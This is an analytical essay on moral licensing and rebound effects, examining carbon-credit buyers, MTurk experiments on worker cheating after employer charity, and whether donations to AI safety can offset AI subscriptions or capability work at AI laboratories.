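This is a working paper, and its method has changed. In a version from January 2026, Panizza and colleagues used a different emissions database and found that emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 12.7%. They later dropped this measure because emissions do not rise in proportion to revenue. The direction of the result stayed the same after these changes, but its size depends on the method.

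### Using past purchases as an instrument

Companies chose whether to leave, so the simple comparison cannot show that leaving caused the cuts. A company that was about to close a coal plant, for example, might have stopped buying credits because it expected to need fewer. Panizza and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that pushes some companies to leave but does not affect their emissions in any other way. If the companies that got a stronger push later emit less, leaving must be the reason.

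Their instrument is the extent to which a company had relied on credits that lost value. They divided credits into kinds by registry and type of project, then calculated each company's exposure:

Z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here s is the share of the company's 2022 credits that were of a given kind, and g is how far that kind's price fell relative to the market, or zero if it did not fall. Suppose 60% of a company's credits were of a kind whose relative price fell by about 40%, which is 0.5 on the paper's logarithmic scale, and the rest kept their value. Its exposure is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. According to the paper's estimates, this makes the company about 16 percentage points more likely to leave than one with no exposure.

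Stopping carbon credit purchases was first estimated to reduce companies' direct emissions by 71%, but a few companies with extreme changes strongly influenced that result. After the researchers limited how much any one company's emissions could change in the analysis, the estimate fell to 59%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 76%.

To see where such a large number comes from, it helps to count companies. The proportions and test statistics in the paper imply that this analysis covered about 340 companies, of which about 57 left. In the less exposed half, about 22 left, and in the more exposed half, about 35. That is only 13 extra departures, or about 8% of the more exposed half. Suppose that emissions in this half fell by an average of 7% more than in the other. If the 13 extra departures account for the whole difference, each of those companies must have cut its emissions by about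 59%. (The actual analysis uses the full range of exposure, but the logic is the same.)

A small difference between the two halves therefore produces a large estimated effect, and any error in the difference is magnified too. If 3 of the 7 percentage points had some other cause, the estimate would drop from 59% to about 40%.

Greater scrutiny after the scandal is another possible cause. A company that had called itself carbon neutral because of discredited credits faced more scrutiny, and could have responded by cutting emissions while switching to better credits or buying fewer. Panizza and colleagues expect some exposed companies to do this. The method would attribute those cuts to the companies that left. More and less exposed companies were similar in size, profitability and emissions before the scandal, but this does not show that they faced the same scrutiny afterwards.

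The price data are also weak. Only 18 kinds of credit had enough trades to measure a price change, and many of the individual prices are estimates from a statistical model.

Panizza and colleagues give two reasons why the instrument could produce a larger estimate than the simple comparison. It measures the effect on companies that stopped buying credits because of the scandal, and these may have relied on cheap credits more than companies that stopped for other reasons. Misclassified companies would also make the simple estimate too small. Both explanations are reasonable, but a 59% cut within two years is hard to believe for companies that depend on long-lived equipment. The instrument was too weak to give a useful estimate for industries in which emissions are hard to cut, such as aviation.

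### Whether giving up credits caused the cuts

In the paper's model, a company wants to keep its reported emissions below a target and can either cut emissions or buy credits. When credits lose their credibility, the company has to replace them with emissions cuts.

If the cuts simply replaced the credits, the two should be about the same size. The median company that left had retired 1,257 credits in 2022 and had direct emissions of about 38,100 tonnes. Dividing one median by the other suggests that credits covered about 3% of a typical company's direct emissions, though this is only a rough estimate. A cut of 19% would be about 7,200 tonnes, nearly six times the amount the credits had covered. A cut of 59% would be about 18 times that amount. Some cuts come in large steps because equipment such as a boiler has to be replaced whole, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap on average.

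Moral licensing could explain a larger gap. Managers who feel their company is doing its part may put off many more cuts than the credits pay for, just as the Memphis households that bought the least green power were the ones that used more electricity. But nobody measured what the managers thought or felt. Panizza and colleagues also use "moral licensing" for any case in which access to credits weakens a company's incentive to cut emissions, even if the company buys credits only because they are cheaper than cuts.

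#### Money that companies no longer spent on credits

The typical company saved far too little by not buying credits for that money to explain deeper emissions cuts. At $10 each, 1,257 credits cost less than $13,000. If internal cuts cost forty times as much per tonne, as Kim and colleagues estimate, that money would pay for a cut of about 30 tonnes.

For a few large buyers, spending on credits was significant. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) describes how Delta Air Lines set aside $1 billion over ten years for credits and for cutting its own emissions. After three years it had spent $284 million on credits. If the budget was $100 million a year, that left $16 million over those three years for cutting its own emissions.

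In September 2022, four months before the rainforest investigation, the airline easyJet announced that it would move the money it had been spending on credits into reducing its own emissions, as part of a plan that included newer aircraft and cleaner fuel. Panizza and colleagues nevertheless give easyJet as an example of a company that left. Its departure and any later emissions cuts came from the same plan, so we cannot say that one caused the other. According to Stolz and Probst, Delta also ended its large-scale offsetting in 2022. The simple comparison does not help with such cases, though the instrument should.

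#### Reputation and new targets

The scandal may also have changed what the public and investors expected from companies. For *Correlation or Causation?* (2025), Lauer, Schneider and colleagues interviewed three companies that use credits and three market intermediaries. Several interviewees said that companies became more reluctant to buy or advertise credits after 2023 because they feared accusations of greenwashing. The interviewees also said that more companies were adopting targets based on climate science, which generally require a company to reduce its own emissions.

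A company that adopted such a target would have less use for credits and would have to cut its emissions. It would stop buying credits and then emit less, even if buying them had never kept it from making cuts. We cannot tell from six interviews how common this was, but it fits the size of the cuts better than the replacement of a few credits does.

#### Lower output and outsourcing

Falling output is a less likely explanation because the analysis controls for revenue and assets, but these are imperfect measures of output. An oil company's revenue can fall because oil is cheaper, even if the company pumps as much as before.

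Outsourcing is harder to rule out. If a retailer sells its lorries and hires a haulage firm, its direct emissions fall and its suppliers' emissions rise, with no benefit to the climate. The estimates of emissions from suppliers and products are far too imprecise to show whether companies did this.

### What the result would mean for total emissions

If stopping credit purchases caused the whole 19% cut in emissions, a company that kept buying credits would emit about 23% more than it would have without them (1/0.81 ≈ 1.23). That rebound is much larger than the 1 to 3% Harding and Rapson found among PG&E's customers.

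Unlike PG&E's customers, most companies offset only part of their emissions. If a company offsets a share c, and E is what it would emit without credits, its net emissions are

E(1 + r)(1 − cq).

Offsetting raises a company's net emissions when cq, the share of emissions it offsets times the fraction of the claimed reductions that are real, is less than r/(1 + r), where r is the rebound. For a 23% rebound, that threshold is 0.19. Stolz and Probst report that Volkswagen offset about half of its emissions from its own operations and purchased energy. At that coverage and rebound, at least 38% of the claimed reductions would have to be real for the company to break even. If a company offsets less than 19% of its emissions, even perfect credits cannot make up for the rebound.

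Most companies in the study were probably in that position. The median company that kept buying credits retired 1,880 of them and had direct emissions of about 28,900 tonnes, which suggests that credits covered 6 or 7% of those emissions. In the January version of their paper, Panizza and colleagues subtracted one tonne of emissions for every credit, as if all credits were perfect. Even then, companies that stopped buying credits reduced their emissions per dollar of revenue by 7.4% more than companies that continued.

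If the rebound effect is real, buying a few credits is worse for the climate than buying none. That would not necessarily mean a company should buy more, because nobody has shown that the rebound would stay the same if it did.

### Studies that compare buyers with non-buyers

Several industry reports found that companies that buy carbon credits cut emissions faster than those that do not. Lauer and colleagues summarise these reports in a review paid for by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that has criticised them. Sylvera, which rates carbon credits, studied 102 large companies and found that buyers cut emissions by 6.2% a year and non-buyers by 3.4%. MSCI Carbon Markets, formerly Trove Research, studied 4,156 companies and found median cuts of about 6% for buyers and 3% for non-buyers. Ecosystem Marketplace examined more than 7,000 companies and found that the 815 buyers were more likely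 to have reduced emissions.

Some in the industry take this as evidence that credits encourage companies to cut emissions. A company that has promised to offset its emissions pays for every tonne it emits, so it saves money by emitting less. But if credits cost $4 a tonne, the company saves money only on cuts that cost less than that, and Lauer and colleagues note that internal cuts usually cost more than credits. The incentive is therefore probably weak, unless the company set a target only because it could buy credits.

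Carbon Market Watch replied that the reports show only a correlation. Richer companies may afford both credits and cuts, and companies under public pressure may do more of both. The mix of industries also matters, because Trove found a significant difference in only three of 11 industries, and two of those were services and financial services, where emissions are relatively easy to cut.

Some of the apparent cuts may also come from accounting rather than lower emissions. Companies can buy renewable energy certificates, which let them report clean electricity whatever power they use. In the Ecosystem Marketplace data, companies that bought carbon credits had higher median emissions from electricity than other companies before these certificates were counted, but lower median emissions afterwards.

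Carbon Market Watch also found that emissions at the 25 largest buyers in that report rose by an average of 10.2% between 2020 and 2021, although the median rise was only 1.0%. This is weak evidence about the effect of credits, because the large buyers included airlines, which were starting to fly more again after the first year of the pandemic. Carbon Market Watch accepts that large companies without credits might have done no better.

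Stolz and Probst compared 89 oil and gas companies, carmakers and airlines, which together retired about a quarter of all credits in 2022. They had usable emissions data for 78 of the companies and controlled for revenue, industry and region. The number of credits a company retired was not significantly related to the change in its direct emissions over about five years, or to how ambitious its climate targets were.

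Stolz and Probst think credits made little difference because companies spent so little on them. Even among the five largest buyers, spending on credits averaged only about 1% of capital investment. This is a good argument that credits rarely use up money companies need to cut emissions, but a weaker one against moral licensing, because a cheap credit could still make managers feel they have done enough. Stolz and Probst also point out that some companies, including Shell and Eni, let credits count towards their emissions targets, which could replace real cuts later. With only 78 companies, they could also have missed a small effect.

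These studies ask different questions, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Question it can answer | Result for emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and non-buyers (Sylvera, MSCI, Ecosystem Marketplace) | Do companies that buy credits tend to cut faster? | Usually yes |
| Heavy and light users in three high-emission industries (Stolz and Probst) | Do companies that retire more credits cut more or less? | No significant difference |
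| Companies that left and companies that stayed (Panizza and colleagues) | Did companies that gave up credits cut more afterwards? | 19% lower direct emissions |
| Companies more and less exposed to credits that lost value (Panizza and colleagues) | Did giving up credits cause the cuts? | 59% lower, if exposure affected emissions only by making companies leave |

The answers are compatible. Suppose a profitable software company buys credits and cuts its emissions by 6% a year, but would have cut them by 8% without credits. A struggling manufacturer buys none and cuts its emissions by 3%. The software company would look better in the industry reports, even though credits are slowing its cuts. If it stopped buying them, its cuts would speed up, as in the study of the 2023 scandal. Stolz and Probst's result also fits, because they studied industries in which emissions are hard to cut, and Panizza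 and colleagues could not measure the effect of leaving the credit market in such industries.

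## Workers told that their employer does good

A company's good deeds might influence its ordinary employees as well as its managers. Staff who hear that their employer gives to charity may feel that they share the credit and are entitled to slack off, or they may become more reluctant to cheat an employer they admire. Two research teams tested this by posing as employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for small payments. In one experiment, telling workers about a donation raised the share who cheated by 24%. In the other, workers who learned that the company gave glasses to poor children made about 22% fewer false reports.

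The experiments test whether an organisation's good deed can license its workers to cheat. They cannot measure a rebound, because giving to charity does not make up for cheating an employer, so neither gift was an offset.

### More cheating after a gift to UNICEF

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired people in the US and India to transcribe ten images of short German texts. The researchers chose this job partly because it was tedious. Workers received 10% of their $1.20 wage when they accepted the job and the rest when they submitted all ten images. One image in ten was too blurry to read, and workers could mark an image as unreadable and skip it without losing pay. Workers could therefore cheat by marking legible images as unreadable, or by taking the advance and never finishing. List and Momeni approved everyone's work on MTurk before offering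 the job, so cheating could not damage a worker's rating.

One group heard nothing about charity. Others read that the firm gave the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. Some of them also read that the firm gave this money "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Two groups saw the message after accepting the job, while a third saw it beforehand and could turn the job down. Each group had about 500 workers.

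| Message about the gift | Marked legible images as unreadable | Took the advance without finishing | Cheated in either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Gift from the firm | 7.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Gift on behalf of the workers | 10.1% | 17.4% | 27.1% |
| Gift from the firm, announced before workers accepted | 7.6% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

The 24% increase is from the first row to the second and third combined, in which 25.9% of workers cheated (p = 0.034). The difference of five percentage points is equivalent to an effect size of about 0.12, much smaller than the average of 0.31 in the first meta-analysis of licensing.

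The version published in 2021 describes more than 1,500 workers, while the working paper describes more than 3,000 and an increase of about 20%. Both seem to report the same experiment, in which 3,022 workers across six groups accepted the job. The 24% figure, which also appears in the working paper's detailed results, comes from three of those groups, with 1,514 workers in total. The 20% may just be rounded, or it may include the workers who saw the message before accepting. With them included, the increase is 19% and no longer statistically significant (p is about 0.08).

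List and Momeni kept this last group separate because people who dislike corporate charity might have turned the job down. But about 95% of workers accepted whether or not they had read about the gift, so selection could have had little effect. The group therefore nearly repeats the test in the second row, but cheating rose by less than half as much.

#### Why List and Momeni infer licensing

In List and Momeni's model, a gift affects workers in two ways. It makes the employer seem kinder, so they are more reluctant to cheat it, but it also improves their image of themselves, so cheating makes them feel less guilty. In simplified notation, a worker keeps cheating until the benefit of skipping one more image, b′(x), only just covers the guilt, g, and the reluctance to hurt a kind employer, a:

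b′(x) = g + a.

The gift lowers g and raises a. Cheating increases if guilt falls by more than reluctance rises.

Cheating increased, and most of all when the workers could claim some credit for the gift. In that group, the share who marked legible images as unreadable nearly doubled (p = 0.008). List and Momeni take this as a sign of licensing. Like the guests at the Nuremberg hostel, the workers had done nothing good themselves, but nobody could think that the gift had cancelled the harm, because a donation to UNICEF does not get the German text transcribed. If the result is real, it is therefore better evidence of licensing than the longer showers were.

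The result may fit moral credentials better than moral credits. Only cheating by marking old German texts as unreadable rose significantly; taking the advance and disappearing did not. Workers who mark a text as unreadable can tell themselves that it really was hard to read, while those who disappear with the advance have less of an excuse. The extra cheating was also fairly mild. Workers who cheated did so on an average of 7.4 of the ten images without the gift and 6.6 with it.

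However, the difference between the two wordings (24.7% versus 27.1%) could easily be due to chance, and an experiment would need about 5,200 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Without that difference, cheating still seems to have risen, but the data don't show why. Workers might have resented an employer that paid $1.20 for about 20 minutes of dull work and then praised its own generosity. The phrase "on behalf of all workers" could have made this worse, since the firm was giving away money in their name that it could have paid them. *The Catch-22 of CSR* (Kurczy, 2018) describes research which found that corporate good works can lower productivity when workers distrust the employer's motives.

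The result is also hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Rotella and her colleagues, in which licensing was strong only among people who knew someone was observing them. These workers were anonymous and had no reputation to protect.

List and Momeni also tested what happens when a firm pays for its gift by cutting wages. The firm paid one group $1.26 and made no gift, paid another $1.20 and made a gift worth 5% of the wage bill, and paid a third $0.90 and made a gift worth 40%, so its total cost stayed the same. Compared with the first group, the share of workers who cheated was 25% higher in the second and more than 50% higher in the third. We cannot tell how much of the increase came from the gift and how much from the lower pay.

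### Fewer false reports at a company that gave away glasses

For *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) hired 697 people on MTurk to make five market-research calls for a fictional glasses company. The researchers secretly owned all five phone numbers and made sure every call went to voicemail. They gave each worker a different extension number to read out, so they could tell who had left which message. Workers could lie by reporting calls they had not made or by inventing survey answers for a bonus of 25 cents each.

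Half of the workers learned that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold. The other half learned that customers who bought one pair got a second one free. Half of each group also signed a pledge to report their calls honestly. The table shows the average number of voicemails, out of five, that workers falsely claimed to have left.

| | Second pair free for the customer | Pair given to a child |
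|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| Honesty pledge | 2.44 | 2.42 |

Among workers who had not signed the pledge, the charitable message reduced false reports by 0.64, or 22%. The pledge alone reduced them by 0.50. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, the effects were 0.65 and 0.54, so Burbano and Chiles describe the employer's good deeds as about as effective as a pledge.

But workers who signed the pledge behaved the same at both companies. Across all workers, the message prevented only about one false report for every three workers, and that result is of borderline statistical significance. Neither the message nor the pledge reduced false bonus claims, which 30% of workers made at least once. Burbano and Chiles suggest that some people will commit this more serious kind of fraud whatever their employer does.

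The message may also have worked for a reason unrelated to morality. Workers had to read it out as part of their script, and some may find it less embarrassing to leave a stranger a message about a charitable company than about a special offer. Such workers would skip fewer calls without feeling any more obliged to be honest.

A separate survey offers some support for the moral explanation. Burbano and Chiles asked 201 full-time American employees to imagine doing the same job. On average, the charitable message did not change how likely they said they were to lie. Those who thought the company was doing good said they would lie less, apparently because they would feel bad about it, while those who did not think so said they would lie more. But participants judged the company only after saying how they would behave, so some may have played down its good deeds to justify their answers.

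#### A larger experiment with a smaller effect

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, ran an experiment with 3,907 workers, who had to copy text into forms on five websites. When the employer said that it gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, 18.8% of workers skipped at least one form, compared with 22.0% when there was no such message. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of about 7.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1 point.

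The fall became statistically significant when Burbano and Chiles adjusted for several other variables, but one of these was how long each worker took to finish. Skipping forms saves time, so this adjustment removes part of the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure. The unadjusted comparison is safer, and it shows at most a modest benefit.

Some workers also read that the employer would check a random 5% of submissions. Among them, the message about giving made almost no difference (18.5% skipped a form, against 19.8%). They were less likely to agree that the employer trusted its workers, which may have made them less responsive to its values.

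In both experiments, workers who reported doing more for charity also cheated more. Burbano and Chiles suggest that people's own good deeds license them to cheat, but their employer's do not. Reverse causation is possible, because workers who had just cheated might have exaggerated their charity to feel better. To check this, the researchers resurveyed about half of the workers from the larger experiment four months later, under a different employer's name, and found the same pattern. But people who habitually lie about their work may also lie about their volunteering in both surveys.

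### Why the results might differ

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. The fairest comparison is between the treatments that simply announced a gift from the firm. The announcement raised cheating by 3.8 percentage points in the UNICEF experiment and lowered it by 3.2 points in the experiment with website forms, but neither change is statistically significant. If the true effects were the same, a seven-point gap would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

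Burbano and Chiles think the wording explains the difference. They point out that cheating increased significantly only when the UNICEF gift was made on behalf of the workers, and argue that companies usually talk about what the company itself does. In terms of List and Momeni's model, workers who share the credit feel less guilt about cheating, while workers who only admire the employer are more reluctant to hurt it. On this view, the risk is greatest when a company matches its employees' donations or organises volunteering, because employees can then feel that they have done good.

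This is plausible, but it rests on the same weak comparison between two wordings. A significant result for one wording but not the other does not show that the wording mattered. The plain announcement also seems to have increased cheating slightly, whereas Burbano and Chiles's theory predicts that it would reduce cheating.

The jobs also differed in who would lose if a worker cheated. The gift to UNICEF depended on the wage bill, and workers who falsely marked images as unreadable still received full pay, so their cheating did not reduce it. The glasses company gave a pair to a child for each pair it sold. If the market research helped it to sell more, a worker who faked the calls could deprive children of glasses as well as harm the company. The employer with the website forms gave a share of its profits, so cheating could reduce its gift too. Perhaps people behave better when cheating would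 undermine the good deed and worse when it would not. No experiment has tested this, but researchers could by linking the gift to wages for some workers and to profits for others.

Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that telling online workers about their employer's charitable giving made them more willing to do extra work, especially if they already cared about helping others. This does not contradict List and Momeni's result, because workers can be willing to do extra work without being honest about it.

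### Whether the work feels meaningful

In *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, Ong and colleagues propose that the effect of an employer's good deeds on its employees depends on whether they find their work meaningful. Those who do would take the good deeds as encouragement to do more good themselves, while those who don't may feel that working for a good company is enough of a contribution.

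Researchers first surveyed 152 employed people about their employer's social responsibility, whether they saw their work as a calling, how many hours they had volunteered in the past year and how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to charity. People with more responsible employers tended to volunteer and give more if they saw their work as a calling, and less if they did not. Generous people may seek out responsible employers, so the survey cannot show what caused the pattern.

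Their second study was an experiment with 240 MTurk workers. Some read about Amazon's environmental work and disaster relief, and others read about its success in retail. Separately, to make the work seem meaningful, half read a story about a researcher whose discoveries had depended on MTurk workers. The other half read about a worker who had benefited from the extra income. Everyone then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to a housing charity.

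| Story about the work | After reading about Amazon's retail success | After reading about Amazon's good deeds |
|---|---|---|
| It helped a researcher | $11.26 | $16.29 |
| It helped the worker | $13.83 | $11.40 |

Being told about Amazon's good deeds had significantly different effects on the two groups, but only the increase in the first row is significant by itself. Participants' willingness to take part in another researcher's unpaid studies followed the same pattern, with no significant fall in the second group. Across both studies, all four results meant to show licensing were in the predicted direction, but none was significant at the 5% level. The evidence that meaningful work encourages consistency is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that dull work encourages licensing.

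The theory only partly explains the experiments on cheating. Transcribing texts in a language one cannot read is nearly meaningless work, so the rise in cheating fits the theory. But few people would regard making five market-research calls as a vocation, and the workers who made them became more honest. Perhaps knowing that sales paid for children's glasses made the calls feel worthwhile, but Burbano and Chiles's survey found no clear sign that the charitable message made people feel they were doing good by working for the company.

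If Ong and colleagues are right, licensing should be less common among people who chose their job because they believe in it, as many AI laboratory staff may have. However, their experiments measured only whether people did less good, not whether they did more harm. Someone who gives more to charity because their work feels meaningful may still see no reason to do less of that work, even if it is harmful.

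## AI users and laboratory staff who would offset with safety donations

The workers in those experiments only read about a gift their employer made. People who offset AI acceleration with safety donations choose and pay for the gift themselves, and they mean it to cancel a harm they are helping to cause. Subscribers to AI chatbots could give a set amount for each dollar they spend, and employees of AI companies could pledge a share of their pay. Nobody knows how large either gift would have to be. One estimate for subscribers has a mean of $0.87 per dollar spent but a median of $0.06. No experiment has tested whether such gifts lead people to buy more AI or to stay longer in jobs that speed up its development, so we can only infer any rebound from other kinds of offset.

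### What it would cost to offset a subscription

In late 2025, a subscriber to Claude, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, built a simple model to estimate how much to donate to AI safety to offset the subscription. The subscriber reasoned that AI companies spend some of their revenue on building more powerful systems, that a sufficiently powerful one might kill everyone, and that each subscription therefore brings that danger slightly closer.

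The model does not need a probability of catastrophe. It estimates what share of all AI companies' spending a subscription causes, then takes the same share of what it would cost to cancel the harm from all that spending:

donation per dollar = v × e × C / T.

Here v is the amount that a dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation, and e is the share of its valuation that a company raises from investors and spends. C is the total cost of cancelling the harm, and T is AI companies' total spending.

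A typical startup in 2025 was worth about seven times its yearly revenue, while investors valued Anthropic at 36 times. The subscriber assumed that companies raise 5 to 20% of their valuation. For C, the subscriber guessed that safety organisations spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, so C ranges from $300 million to $10 billion. The table shows the calculation with inputs from the middle and top of these ranges.

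| Step | Central inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue (v) | $7 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised and spent (e) | 12.5% | 20% |
| Extra spending (v × e) | $0.88 | $7.20 |
| Cost of cancelling all the harm (C) | $3.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Total AI company spending (T) | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Donation per $1 of subscription | $0.05 | $1.09 |

The central result is close to the model's median. The high result is 23 times larger because the model multiplies its inputs together. A small chance of such a high result raises the mean a lot without changing the median. If the central result had a 90% chance and the high result a 10% chance, the median would still be $0.05 but the mean would be $0.15.

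Even so, inputs within these ranges cannot produce a mean of $0.87. Half of the model's results are below $0.06, so even if the rest were all $1.09, the mean would be only about $0.58. The model must therefore include some much more extreme inputs. If its results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice when quantities are multiplied together, the worst tenth of cases accounts for about 85% of the mean. In those cases, a subscriber would have to give at least $1.16 per dollar.

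Someone who gives $0.87 per dollar spent on AI will probably give far more than is needed to offset the harm. But the gift covers the smallest share of the damage in the cases where AI spending does the most. A subscriber who cares mainly about those cases has little reason to be reassured by having covered the average harm.

The $66 billion figure is also too low on the subscriber's own assumptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised about $63 billion in 2025. If they account for half of AI companies' spending and the money lasts 18 months, the total is $84 billion a year.

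Later figures are much higher. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would reach $725 billion in 2026. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?*, a history of AI safety research, that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. These totals are not directly comparable with the $66 billion, since they include data centres for ordinary cloud services and leave out what AI companies spend on salaries.

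Putting $725 billion into the formula would reduce the mean donation to about $0.08, but this would be a mistake if the cost of cancelling the harm rises with spending, as it probably does. The mean donation depends on C/T, the cost of cancelling the harm from an average dollar of spending, and higher company spending than expected is not evidence that each dollar does less harm.

The subscriber admitted to having no idea what C really is, and to assuming that enough money could make AI safe, which is "clearly false". Some people think that Anthropic is the least dangerous AI company and that helping it is good, and if they are right, there is no harm to offset.

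### Whether subscribers would buy more

The subscriber decided to give an extra $240 a year, the same amount spent on Claude. Ladish's two gifts also added up to the full price of a subscription. The Claude user subscribed before the gift, so the gift cannot have caused the subscription, although it may make renewing easier.

Because the model measures harm only through revenue, a flat monthly fee limits the rebound. A subscriber who feels less guilty may use the chatbot more, but the company still receives the same $20. The measured harm would increase only if the subscriber kept the subscription for longer, upgraded it or bought another.

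The risk is greater for someone who subscribes only because they can offset. They would otherwise have done no harm, so the donation has to cancel all the harm from the subscription. Under the lognormal assumption, donating one dollar for each dollar spent on the subscription is enough in almost nine cases out of ten. In the remaining cases, the option to offset has led to net harm that would not otherwise have happened.

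### A pledge for laboratory staff

In 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in an online discussion that safety staff at AI laboratories promise not to do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. They would accept a project only if they thought it did more good than harm, even when other work offered an easier path to promotion. They would also stay in touch with people outside the laboratories who could criticise their reasoning.

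Another participant suggested that employees could instead offset the harm of capability work by donating a share of their pay to safety organisations. The participant recognised moral licensing as a risk and asked whether the right share was 1%, 10%, 50%, 100%, 200% or more.

One person estimated that laboratory staff would need to donate about 100% of their salaries, on average, to offset their work. They guessed that a unit of safety work does 20 times as much good as a unit of capability work does harm, but that money buys very little good safety work. The person who proposed the donation pledge thought 10% might be reasonable. Spending on capabilities was roughly a thousand times spending on safety. A universal 10% pledge could bring that ratio down to ten to one if companies spent all their money on salaries, or to about 48 to one if salaries were a fifth of spending.

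The subscriber's assumptions imply a smaller pledge. Cancelling the harm from $66 billion of spending would cost $300 million to $10 billion, or 0.5 to 15% of that spending. If a dollar of salary does as much harm as an average dollar of company spending, an employee would need to give 0.5 to 15% of their pay. A talented researcher probably speeds up AI more than this calculation assumes. The right amount is very uncertain, as the gap between 0.5% and 100% shows.

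### Objections to the pledge

Several participants thought the harm could not be given a monetary value. One argued that no realistic donation could make up for helping to end the world, and another argued that some kinds of help do not cancel some kinds of harm. On this view, q is unknown and could be close to zero.

Another critic objected to economic reasoning as a way of getting around moral obligations, and asked what would happen if the law let people offset a murder. The critic was probably Ngo, since the comment promised a second part of a retrospective and *What just happened?* is the second part of one. The proposer replied that hardly anyone thinks capability work is like murder, and that society accepts carbon offsets and charges for pollution.

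The effect on behaviour depends mainly on whether a price would replace a restraint that people already feel, as the fine for parents who collected their children late from day care in Haifa seems to have done. Many capability researchers may feel no duty to slow down, and asking them to pay for the harm could suggest to them that their work is harmful. A pledge might therefore create guilt in people who had none while relieving it in those who already worried.

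#### Gifts that repeat the donor's own strategy

Some people join AI companies because they think safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems. One critic argued that if they then donate to organisations with the same strategy, they add to any harm that strategy does. If working closely with AI companies mostly speeds up AI development, both the job and the donation speed it up.

Safety research has arguably sped up AI development before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Ngo argues that safety researchers did much of the work on this technique and that it helped make ChatGPT possible, which drew billions of dollars into AI. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times larger without this training. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique,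 thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without it. One participant in the discussion argued that alignment depends on the details of real systems, so researchers who refuse to advance capabilities at all will contribute little to safety.

A gift that makes AI arrive sooner without making it safer has a negative q. It adds to the harm even if the donor's behaviour does not change and the recipient is called a safety organisation. The critic proposed choosing recipients who would limit the damage if the donor's strategy turned out to be wrong. For example, an employee who hopes to make a laboratory safer from inside could fund people who want outside regulators to restrain it.

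#### A reason to keep earning

Donors who value what their gifts achieve have another reason to keep a high salary, which could affect whether they leave a job. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 at an AI company and could earn $300,000 elsewhere, but would pay $120,000 a year to avoid the discomfort of doing harmful work. After subtracting the discomfort, the current job is worth $280,000 to them, so they leave.

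Now suppose the researcher pledges 10% of their pay and believes this cancels the harm. The job is worth $360,000 to them after the gift, so they stay. If the gift removes only half of their discomfort, the two jobs are worth the same. But if they also value each dollar the safety organisation receives at 50 cents of their own money, the $40,000 gift adds $20,000 to the value of the job, and they stay.

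One participant therefore suggested that employees should keep about $100,000 and give everything else to a random, ineffective charity. The researcher in the example would lose the reason to earn more and most of the reason to do whatever the company asks. This gift would cancel none of the harm (q = 0) but could reduce the amount of harmful work (r < 0). If it led people to spend 10% less time on capability work, harm would fall from 100 to 90. A safety donation that cancelled 10% of the harm but led to 10% more capability work would leave harm at 99.

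The obvious drawback is that safety organisations would get nothing. Few people would sign, and those who did might already be the least influenced by money.

The same critics disagreed about what a pledge is for. One said it could stop bad practices from gradually becoming normal, show others that the signatory can be trusted, or make it easier to resist pressure inside the company. This critic thought an offset does none of these things. Gao's pledge would at least restrict which projects people accept, though another participant doubted that employees would keep such a promise once it required a sacrifice.

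We have little evidence about how money affects the judgement of AI laboratory staff. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their shares to charity wrote that owning shares did not affect their decisions much, but this is weak evidence because people are not always aware of what influences them. The employee had also considered giving up all of their shares, so that at least one person at the company would visibly be free of that bias. This suggests that they saw a difference between giving money away and having no stake in the company.

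### When staying longer cancels the gift

A capability researcher who stays in the job longer because a gift eases their discomfort does extra harm, and the gift backfires if that extra harm exceeds the harm it offsets. Suppose they would have stayed for five years without the pledge, do the same harm each year, and give 10% of their pay for as long as they stay. The total offset then grows with the time they stay, and the gift backfires if r is greater than q/(1 − q), where r is the extra time as a fraction of the original five years and q is the fraction of each year's harm that the gift offsets.

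| Share of pay needed to cancel the harm | Quality of a 10% gift (q) | Extra time that would erase the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | No amount |
| 50% | 0.2 | 15 months |
| 100% | 0.1 | 6.7 months |
| 200% | 0.05 | 3.2 months |

If fully offsetting a year's work takes a year's pay, as the first answer in the discussion suggested, staying an extra seven months makes the pledge worse than no pledge. Fewer extra months would be enough if each year of capability work became more harmful as AI systems improved.

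However, leaving a job does not remove all of the job's harm, because the company can hire a replacement. If the replacement would do 80% as much harm, the researcher is responsible for only the remaining 20%. In the third row, they would then need to give 20% of their pay instead of 100%, and the 10% gift would have a q of 0.5. They would have to stay another five years to erase the gift's benefit.

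Staying at a laboratory could even reduce harm. One participant argued that when a worried employee quits, the replacement will be slightly less competent but much less aware of the risks. Another replied that people can also influence a company from outside, and that Daniel Kokotajlo did more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have done by staying. We therefore may not know whether staying longer is a rebound effect for safety staff. It is more clearly one for someone who thinks their own work is harmful and stays only because of the donation.

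### What carries over from earlier evidence

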